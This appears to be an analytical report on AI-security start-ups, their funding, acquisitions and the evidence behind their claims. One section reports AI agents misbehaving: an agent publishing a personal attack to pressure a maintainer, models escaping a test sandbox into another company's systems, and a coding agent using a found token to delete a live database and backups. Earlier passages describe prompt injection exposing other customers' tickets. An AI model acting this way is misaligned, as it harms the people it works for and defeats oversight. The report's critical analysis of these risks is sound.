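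The story is believable, given how little skill prompt injection can require. But it also suggests a simpler remedy than Golan's. The agent could reveal other customers' tickets only because it had access to them. Ordinary access control, the kind of limit David C recommends, would have prevented this by restricting each conversation to the logged-in customer's records. A guardrail could have helped too, but only if it recognised the user's trick.

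Lasso made a more alarming claim. According to SiliconANGLE, it said its red team had obtained every patient record at a global healthcare provider and had been able to alter prescriptions. This was a test, so it isn't evidence that criminals have done the same. Lasso did not say whether the testers attacked a live system or a copy, what access they started with, or how much of the attack went through an LLM. These details affect what the test shows, since reaching the records from a public chatbot is quite different from reaching them from an employee's account.

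Both stories also come from people who could choose which ones to tell. If Lasso reached every record at one organisation out of a hundred tested, the result would be serious for that provider but weak evidence about the typical customer. The story would support the company's warnings much better if most of its tests had succeeded. Lasso could show how often they did by publishing the results of all its tests with the customers' names removed.

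### What the usage figures count

Golan told VentureBeat that Prompt had catalogued more than 12,000 AI apps, that it saw 50 new ones a day, and that about 40% of them train on users' data by default. These figures count every app equally, including those that almost nobody uses, and they depend on what Prompt considers an AI app.

The 40% is the share of apps in the catalogue that train on user data, not the share of what employees type that is used for training. If a company's staff do 95% of their AI work in five well-known tools that don't train on their data by default, at most 5% of that work could be used for training. A model trained on a document won't necessarily repeat it to a stranger, although a company with valuable secrets may not want to take the chance.

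Growth figures have similar problems. VentureBeat estimated that the number of shadow AI apps was growing by 5% a month. For a catalogue of 12,000, that would be 600 new apps a month, or about 20 a day, less than half of Golan's figure of 50. VentureBeat and Golan may be counting different things, since an app can exist without any employee using it.

VentureBeat supported Golan's account with figures from IBM and Cyberhaven, which also sell security products. Cyberhaven found that 73.8% of workplace ChatGPT accounts were unauthorised and that business use of AI had grown 61-fold in two years. Its data probably comes from organisations that use its software, which may not resemble others. An unauthorised account also doesn't show that data leaked, and 61-fold growth may mean little if use was very low to begin with.

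VentureBeat, citing IBM's 2025 data, reported that 97% of organisations with a breach lacked basic controls on access to AI. It's impossible to tell whether the controls make a difference without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, since that could also be 97%. VentureBeat also put the cost of a breach involving shadow AI at $4.63 million, 16% above average. Shadow AI may not be the cause of the extra expense, because companies with a lot of it may be careless in other ways too.

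None of these figures measures how often confidential data reached the wrong person through an AI tool, which is what a buyer would most want to know. A good estimate would need to include companies without monitoring software, which are the least able to count their own leaks.

### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

The companies say much less about models that pursue unwanted goals when nobody has attacked them or configured them badly, a risk that AI developers take seriously. Anthropic (2026) calls it "agentic misalignment" and gives the example of an OpenClaw agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, an open-source software library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI’s agent escaped its sandbox during a security test* (2026), OpenAI models got out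 of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to complete the task OpenAI had set them.

Experts disagree about what such incidents mean. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming by AI models, told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly taken useful steps that their operators had not authorised. This had happened at several developers, which suggested to him that the problem may be hard to fix. A sceptic in the same article replied that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Lasso uses "rogue" in a way closer to the sceptic's view, since it looks for a configuration error or a manipulator behind the behaviour.

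Zenity addresses the subject most directly. In *Goal Misalignment*, Wise distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that drift into doing the wrong thing on their own. Her main example of drift is a coding agent at a company called PocketOS. The agent ran into a permissions problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It found an access token, assumed that the token worked only in staging, and used it to delete some storage. But the token covered all of the company's infrastructure at its hosting provider, and in about nine seconds the agent had deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

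Wise concludes that permissions alone can't prevent such accidents, because the agent had valid access. She recommends monitoring agents' intentions, which Zenity sells. The example doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the live database would have survived if the token had been limited to staging, as the agent assumed. Wise also recommends hard limits on irreversible actions such as deletion, which would have protected the database too.

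Her list of causes is narrower than the term "misalignment" suggests. It covers false assumptions, corrupted context, poorly written instructions, excessive permissions and the model's inability to separate instructions from data. It leaves out training that gives a model goals its developers didn't intend, which is a central concern of alignment researchers. Zenity Labs has come closer to that concern by proposing a method for monitoring what it calls "agentic emergent misalignment". Lasso Security's *Intent Security for Agentic Anomalies* lists "goal manipulation and misalignment" as a single item among the threats that the company's software detects.

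The difference affects which products could help. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* observes that in incidents without an attacker, prompt filters "had nothing to bite on", because the agents were already inside and using permissions they had been given. Cyera sells data security, so it has reasons to play down filters, but it is right that a filter that looks for hostile text can't help if nobody wrote any. Limits on what an agent can reach or delete work the same way whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goal. Monitoring the agent's actions could also help, if the software can recognise a harmful action and stop it in less than nine seconds.

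## Funding, acquisitions and what buyers paid for

Investors and larger security companies have paid a lot for these start-ups, even though there seems to be no public independent test of how well their products detect attacks. Tenable, Cato Networks and SentinelOne each bought one between May and September 2025. The start-ups that stayed independent have raised much more money than the three that were acquired.

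Most of the prices are uncertain. In the table, "disclosed" means the buyer published the figure, "reported" means it came from the press, and "estimated" means it came from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies.

| Company | Money raised | Lead or main investors | Outcome | Price or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Security | $23m | Hetz Ventures, Jump Capital | Sold to SentinelOne, September 2025 | $160.2m (disclosed); $250m–$300m (reported) |
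| Aim Security | $28m | YL Ventures, Canaan Partners | Sold to Cato Networks, September 2025 | $350m (reported); $375m (estimated) |
| Apex Security | – | Sequoia Capital | Sold to Tenable, May 2025 | $100m–$105m (reported) |
| Lasso Security | Over $37m | Entrée Capital, ClearSky | Independent; raised $30m in September 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Zenity | $185m | Norwest | Independent; raised $125m in August 2026 | Not disclosed |
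| Noma Security | $132m | Evolution Equity Partners | Independent; raised $100m in July 2025 | $400m (reported) |

### The Prompt sale

SentinelOne, which is listed in New York, bought Prompt Security for $160.2 million in a deal that closed on 5 September 2025, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). The price consisted of $133.6 million in cash, $17.2 million in shares, $0.9 million in stock options and $8.6 million that SentinelOne held back in case it had claims against the sellers. A quarterly report a few months earlier (SentinelOne, 2025) gave a total of $159.3 million, and the holdback accounts for the whole difference. The company still calls the figures preliminary.

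SentinelOne assigned $20 million of the price it paid for Prompt Security to the company's technology, $1.6 million to its customer relationships and $7.4 million to its other assets, less its debts. The remaining $131.3 million, or 82% of the price, is goodwill, the part that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets. SentinelOne attributes the goodwill mainly to Prompt's staff and the benefits it expects from combining the businesses. Accounting rules don't let a buyer list employees as a separate asset, so much of the price of a small company with a skilled team is normally recorded as goodwill.

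Goodwill also made up most of the price in two other SentinelOne acquisitions. It was 82% for Observo, a data company bought in the same month as Prompt Security, and 88% for PingSafe, a cloud security company bought in 2024. The high share for Prompt Security therefore isn't a sign that SentinelOne overpaid.

SentinelOne expects Prompt's technology to lose its value unusually quickly. It gave the technology a useful life of two years, compared with five for Observo's and PingSafe's. The short life may reflect how fast AI is changing, or a plan to rebuild the product inside SentinelOne's own software. SentinelOne evidently didn't think it was buying a lasting technical lead, though the product could still work after 2027.

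SentinelOne wasn't paying for large existing sales either. Prompt's customer relationships made up only 1% of the price. SentinelOne had revenue of about $1 billion that year and judged that adding Prompt's earlier results to its own would have made no material difference.

### Why the press figures were higher

The day before SentinelOne announced the deal, Globes' *SentinelOne to buy Israeli startup Prompt Security for $300m* (2025) cited sources who put the price at $250 million to $300 million. CTech's *SentinelOne announces Prompt Security acquisition, expands into GenAI security* gave about $250 million, and CTech's *This is our AI advantage* repeated that figure three weeks later, after SentinelOne's quarterly earnings call. A price of $180 million is also attributed to the call.

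Stock tied to continued employment almost exactly accounts for the difference between $160 million and $180 million. Accountants treat shares that a founder would lose by leaving early as pay for future work, so they leave them out of the purchase price. SentinelOne reports that it left out shares and options worth $46.9 million for this reason when it bought PingSafe.

For Prompt, the amount has to be worked out from other numbers in the annual report:

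- SentinelOne issued 1,555,099 shares for Prompt but counted only $17.2 million of stock in the price. At $19.10 a share, the average value of the restricted shares it granted that year, this covers about 900,000 shares. The other 655,000 or so were worth about $12.5 million.
- It also took over 415,109 stock options from Prompt. They were worth about $7.5 million at that share price, after subtracting what the holders must pay to use them, but SentinelOne counted only $0.9 million. That leaves another $6.6 million.

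Adding both amounts to $160.2 million gives about $179 million. To check the share calculation, the same method can be applied to the Observo deal, where it leaves about 2.46 million shares outside the price. The total for the two deals is then 3.11 million, almost the same as the 3,108,988 restricted shares SentinelOne granted that year.

This still leaves a gap of at least $70 million between the accounts and the press figures. SentinelOne also recorded $30 million in tax for bringing Prompt's intellectual property into its corporate structure, but that money goes to the Israeli tax authority, and including it brings the total to only about $209 million. The press's sources may have included later stock awards to Prompt's staff, which the annual report doesn't list separately, or they may have guessed too high. The best figure for what SentinelOne agreed to give Prompt's owners and staff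 is about $180 million, including the part they had to stay at the company to earn.

Globes calculated that the sale was worth up to five times Prompt's November 2024 valuation, which PitchBook put at $60 million. At $180 million, the price was three times the valuation from ten months earlier, still a very good result for the investors, who included the technology companies Okta and F5.

### Aim and Apex

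Cato is a private company and did not disclose what it paid for Aim. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives a reported price of $350 million, while Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) cites PitchBook's estimate of $375 million. These figures are close but may not be independent. Reports of Prompt's price also agreed fairly well, but they were at least $70 million above the figure in SentinelOne's accounts.

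If Cato did pay $350 million for Aim, the price was almost $9 million for each of Aim's 40 employees and equal to about 86% of the $409 million Cato had raised in its latest funding round. That round included $50 million that Cato announced on the same day as the purchase. Cato may have paid partly in shares, as SentinelOne did.

Aim raised $10 million in January 2024 and $18 million that June. Lennon dates the second round to June 2025, less than three months before Cato bought the company, but SiliconANGLE dates it to June 2024 and covered it that year. Aim therefore went more than a year without announcing new funding before the sale.

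Tenable's purchase of Apex was smaller. CTech gives the price as $100 million and Globes as $105 million.

### Why the buyers wanted them

Prompt had to persuade each new customer to install a browser extension and a program on every computer. SentinelOne can offer Prompt's checks to customers that already run its security software on their computers. It also sells almost everything through distributors, resellers and similar partners, who can add Prompt to what they offer. After buying Prompt and Observo, SentinelOne gave one executive a stock award that pays from nothing to twice its target, depending on recurring revenue from the acquired business, so it clearly expects the two companies to bring in sales as well as engineers.

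Cato bought Aim, its first acquisition, for a similar reason. Cato's customers already send their network traffic through its cloud service, where Aim's software can inspect the part that goes to AI tools. Cato had more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue at the time, so the deal gave Aim access to many paying customers.

CTech reported in August 2025 that Lasso, Aim and another start-up, Pillar Security, had received offers in the preceding weeks, and named Check Point, Zscaler and F5 as possible buyers. Check Point sells firewalls, Zscaler carries companies' traffic through its cloud much as Cato does, and F5's products sit in front of its customers' applications. All three already had control over customers' traffic, so they could inspect AI traffic with little new for customers to install.

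The buyers could also have built their own filters, since free guardrails already existed, but buying a company was faster and rivals were already doing it. CTech reported that Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $700 million in April 2025 and that Cisco bought Robust Intelligence for $500 million the year before. Aim also had a well-known research team, and SiliconANGLE and Lennon both mentioned EchoLeak in their reports on the sale.

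### Prompt and Aim after the sales

Prompt appears to be doing well inside SentinelOne, though the published figures don't show its results separately. In August 2026 Tomer Weingarten, SentinelOne's chief executive, called Prompt the company's fastest-growing platform product and said Bell Canada had chosen it to secure its network, according to CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. He also said annual recurring revenue from AI security had tripled in a year.

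That last figure is hard to interpret, partly because it includes Purple AI, a different kind of product that helps security staff investigate threats. SentinelOne also didn't own Prompt a year earlier, so if the earlier figure left Prompt out, some of the growth came from buying the company rather than selling more of its product. Weingarten expects AI security to pass $100 million in recurring revenue eventually, so it was still below that level. SentinelOne's total revenue was $292 million in that quarter alone.

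To cut costs, SentinelOne announced in May 2026 that it would reduce its workforce by about 8%. It lost $93.4 million in the quarter that ended in July. CTech doesn't report whether the cuts affected Prompt Security's team.

Much less is known about Aim. Cato planned to build Aim's functions into its main service in early 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did so on time. Cato hasn't published sales figures for Aim, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher reported price was justified.

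### The companies that stayed independent

Lasso was still independent a year after it reportedly received an acquisition offer. ClearSky led its $30 million funding round in September 2026, and the new investors included Singtel Innov8, the investment arm of a Singapore telecoms group. Lasso plans to hire engineers and sell more to the US government and regulated industries.

SiliconANGLE reported Lasso's claim that its revenue had grown by more than 500% in twelve months, to over six times the earlier figure. Lasso didn't disclose that figure, but its sales were close to $1 million in late 2024. If they were at least that high a year before the funding announcement, they would have reached at least $6 million by the announcement, and possibly several times more.

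Zenity is much larger, with 230 employees. Norwest led its $125 million round, and SiliconANGLE lists Qumra Capital, Vertex Ventures and Intel Capital among the other investors. Kliger told Gordon that customers in Japan, South Korea and Singapore were coming to the company without much effort. He declined to disclose its valuation or whether it is profitable. The security chief of SoftBank's telecoms business praised the product in the funding announcement, but another part of SoftBank was investing in the round, so his praise is weaker evidence than an unconnected customer's.

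Noma raised its $100 million in July 2025. Sources told Globes that the round valued the company at $400 million (*AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*). That is more than twice what SentinelOne agreed to pay for Prompt a few days later, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. Investors in a funding round usually get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold for a low price, so they can accept a higher valuation than a buyer would. Noma doesn't seem to have announced another round since. It was still independent in September 2026, when Gartner included it in a comparison of start-ups (Noma Security, *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant*, 2026).

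Newer companies have also raised money quickly:

- Neo announced $100 million in July 2026 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer Venture Partners, Globes reported. Its founding team includes former SentinelOne employees.
- AIR Security, which checks the tools and extensions that agents use, had raised $50 million by September in a round led by Sequoia. It was seven months old, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап разработал систему безопасности для ИИ-агентов* (2026).
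- Bay, which monitors companies' agents, raised $37 million in November. Assaf Rappaport of Wiz is one of its backers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cyber startup Bay raises $37m., with backing from Assaf Rappaport*.
- Rein raised $25 million in October. It told Orbach that its revenue had grown eightfold since January, again without giving a starting figure.
- Dante raised $10 million in November.

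Together with Lasso and Zenity, these companies announced $377 million in about five months, roughly twice the price of Prompt.

### Can the specialists last?

The main threat to the independent companies is that customers will get the same protection from suppliers they already use, possibly including AI developers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak in their own products, which protected every customer at once, and Gruss of Aim expected developers to solve more of the problem themselves. Anthropic bought a cybersecurity start-up in October 2026, according to *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026), but that alone doesn't show that it intends to compete with companies like Lasso.

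The specialists still have a good case, because a business may use Copilot for email, Agentforce for customer records and Claude for programming, and it will want one set of rules for all of them. Microsoft has little reason to supervise Anthropic's agents. Some customers will also want a separate company to check an AI developer's work, especially when the developer considers a weakness acceptable and doesn't fix it.

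Independence from any one AI developer is less of an advantage against large security companies, because they have it too. SentinelOne and Cato can cover many AI tools, and a customer may prefer adding a feature to an existing contract over buying from another start-up. Finding shadow AI and stopping employees from pasting confidential data into AI tools are probably the easiest functions for large security companies to add, because both depend mostly on access to the device or the network.

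Controlling agents is harder to absorb in this way because many agents run in other companies' clouds, and judging their actions requires detailed knowledge of each service. Kliger argues that Zenity's focus on agents sets it apart from earlier companies that checked models and prompts. His argument is stronger than the usual claim to be unique, but a large company could gain the same lead through an acquisition.

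Large companies are already buying in neighbouring fields. In July 2026 Cyera agreed to pay $1 billion for Oasis Security, which manages the accounts and access rights of software and AI agents (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About Cyera’s Deal To Acquire Oasis Security*). Cyera confirmed the price. In October Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion, partly to improve its AI security. Oasis and Varonis are bigger businesses than Prompt was, so the prices don't show that access control is worth more than filtering. Cyera is itself a start-up, founded in 2021, which shows that a specialist can become a buyer if it grows fast enough.

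How much a company has raised affects which outcomes its investors can accept. Lasso's investors have put in a little over $37 million and could still do well from a sale at Prompt's price. Zenity's investors have put in $185 million, more than SentinelOne agreed to pay for Prompt, so they need a much larger sale or for the company to succeed on its own.
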